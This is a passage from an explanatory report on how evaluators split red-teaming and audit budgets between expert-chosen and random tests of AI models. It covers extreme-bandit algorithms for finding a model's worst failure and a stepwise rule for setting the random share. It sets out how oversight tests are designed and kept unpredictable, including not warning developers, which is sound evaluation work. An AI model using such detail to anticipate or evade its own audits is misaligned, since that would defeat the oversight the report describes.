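The proposal is meant to detect a general loss of understanding, which a small random sample can do. Severe failures in AI models are harder to detect this way. If 1% of deployments had one, it would take 459 random tests to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one, and at 0.1% it would take about 4,600. Bodkin and colleagues also say that auditors need to rely more on signs of risk when failures are rarer.

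Under the proposal, auditors may normally look into a piece of work and decide that it doesn't need a full audit, but they must complete every audit selected by random sampling. This rule would improve any mixed system. Without it, auditors could cancel the random audits that looked dull, and the random sample would become another expert sample. The proposal also requires separate reports on audits chosen for coverage and audits chosen for risk, because a combined failure rate would depend on the proportion of each.

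No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to encourage staff to understand their work better. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated systems more carefully, but it didn't involve a lottery. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI may be well placed to run a first trial, since the audits require long-term access to a company's staff and code.

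### Searching for the single worst failure

An evaluator may care more about the worst failure in the pool than about the number of failures. In a *bandit* problem, each source of results is an "arm" that the player can try repeatedly. Rules such as Thompson sampling look for the arm with the best average result. In the extreme bandit version of the problem, only the largest result counts.

Suppose every test of a model produces some amount of harm. Model A's harms follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 units. Model B's follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and a mean of 3 units, so its smallest possible harm is 1 unit. A method for finding the model with the highest average harm would select A.

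The expected worst result in n tests of A is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like the logarithm of n. For B, Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, a paper they first presented in 2014, give an approximation for large n that applies to any Pareto-like tail with α above 1. When the smallest harm is 1 unit, it is

n^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 1.5, the second factor is about 2.68.

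| Tests | Expected worst result, model A | Expected worst result, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 13 |
| 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 268 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 1,240 |

B's expected worst result overtakes A's at about 80 tests, but a few enormous results raise B's expected value. In 80 tests, the median worst result is about 48 for A and 24 for B, and B's median doesn't overtake A's until about 340 tests. An evaluator with a budget of 100 tests would therefore usually see a worse failure from A, even though B is the more dangerous model in widespread use.

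Carpentier and Valko tested ExtremeHunter, an algorithm that estimates how heavy each source's tail is and predicts the largest result that source could produce within the budget. In one simulation, the source with the heaviest tail produced zero 80% of the time, so another source had a higher average. A standard method that looks for the highest average settled on that other source and found smaller extremes than ExtremeHunter did. When the source with the heaviest tail also had the highest average, the standard method did well and identified that source sooner than ExtremeHunter did.

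Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, describe a simpler algorithm, QoMax-ETC. For a set of models and a total budget of T tests, it works like this:

1. Choose a number of batches, b, and a batch size, m.
2. Test every model b × m times and divide its results into b batches of m.
3. Record the worst result in each batch.
4. Take the median of these worst results for each model.
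5. Spend the rest of the budget on the model with the highest median.

The batches make the comparison less dependent on luck. If the evaluator compared only the worst result from each model, one freak result could determine the choice. With large enough batches, the chance of choosing the wrong model falls exponentially as the number of batches grows.

Baudry and colleagues recommend testing each model in about (log T)² batches of log T tests, using natural logarithms. With T = 100, that is about 98 tests per model, so the first model would use nearly the whole budget. With T = 10,000, it is about 780, which is practical for automated prompts but not for red-teaming campaigns.

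The recommended batches would also be too small for models A and B. With T = 10,000, each batch contains about nine tests, and the median worst result in a batch is 26 for A and 6 for B. The algorithm would almost certainly choose A and run its remaining tests, more than 8,000, on the wrong model. Each batch would need more than about 340 tests for B to have the higher median worst result. The algorithm's guarantee applies only when batches are large enough, and the evaluator doesn't know in advance how large that is.

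*Max K-armed bandit* (Achab, Clémençon and colleagues, 2017) describes another approach, in which an ordinary bandit method ignores every result below a high threshold. The choice of threshold matters a great deal, because A produces more than 50 units of harm 2.4 times as often as B, but B produces more than 100 units 22 times as often as A. Achab and colleagues note that their method needs some advance knowledge of how much the tails differ. They also cite a proof that, when results have no upper limit, no method can be sure of matching the best choice without restrictive assumptions about the distributions.

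These algorithms are therefore most useful for large automated searches in which a program can score the harm of each result. An evaluator with 20 campaigns to assign won't have enough data to compare tails and will have to judge which systems could do the most damage.

### Setting and revising the random share

This procedure is for an evaluator who tests a pool of models repeatedly and mainly wants to find severe failures. Each step ends with a note on what supports it.

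1. Decide what counts as a severe failure and what the tests are for. If the aim is to estimate the total, use Neyman's formula with rough failure rates. If it is to find failures, continue with the steps below. (The choice of aim is a judgement. The formula is proven.)
2. Have the experts rank the pool and record their reasons. Give them most of the budget, but stop following the list where the expected lift no longer justifies the time spent choosing. (The stopping rule is arithmetic. Until there are test results, the lift is a guess.)
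3. Start with a random share of about 20%. (This is a judgement. The examples from tax and farm payments range from 10% to 37.5%, and none of them involves AI.)
4. Decide what failure rate among low-ranked deployments would change the plan, and work out how many random tests would probably reveal it. For a rate of 2%, an 80% chance takes 80 tests. (The rate is a judgement and the number of tests is arithmetic.)
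5. Draw the random picks from the whole pool, with a known chance above zero for every item. Don't let anyone cancel a pick or warn a developer. (Statistical theory supports the known chances, and the deterrence condition supports keeping the draw unpredictable.)
6. Test expert and random picks in the same way and report their results separately. (The airport study is evidence of how unequal checks can distort a comparison.)
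7. If a random pick exposes a severe failure that the experts ranked low, test similar deployments, ask the experts to revise their criteria, and raise the random share to about 30% for the next round. (The follow-up tests have a statistical basis. The 30% is a judgement.)
8. If about 80 random tests expose no such failure and the experts' lowest picks still have a clear lift, reduce the share to about 10%, but not to zero. (The tax study offers some support for 10%, although its failures were far more common.)
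9. Return to 20% when a new generation of models enters the pool or the experts change. (This is a judgement, based on the fact that old results may no longer apply.)

In the example with 1,000 deployments, a 20% share gives about 20 random tests per round, so step 4 takes four rounds. If the low-ranked deployments fail at 0.1%, 80 tests among them have an 8% chance of triggering step 7 unnecessarily. If they fail at 2%, the chance of triggering it is 80%. A single failure is a reason to run more tests but not to change the whole plan, because one failure in 20 tests is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

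Four clean rounds don't prove that the low-ranked deployments are safe either. After 80 clean tests, their failure rate is probably below about 4%, but 4% of 900 is still 36 deployments. If harm is heavy-tailed, one of those could cause more of it than all the failures the experts have found. This is why the reduction in step 8 stops at 10%.

The right share for random selection also depends on whether the evaluator is choosing prompts, deployments or whole models. Random prompts take so little time that an evaluator can run thousands without cutting the experts' tests much. For deployments, a 20% share would cut the experts' tests substantially. For whole models, an evaluator who runs five campaigns a year would have one random campaign, and would need 80 years to complete step 4. Several institutes could shorten this by pooling their tests. An evaluator working alone could replace the random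 campaign with brief automated tests of many randomly chosen models. These would miss failures that take a skilled attacker weeks to find, but could show whether the experts are ignoring models with common and obvious failures.
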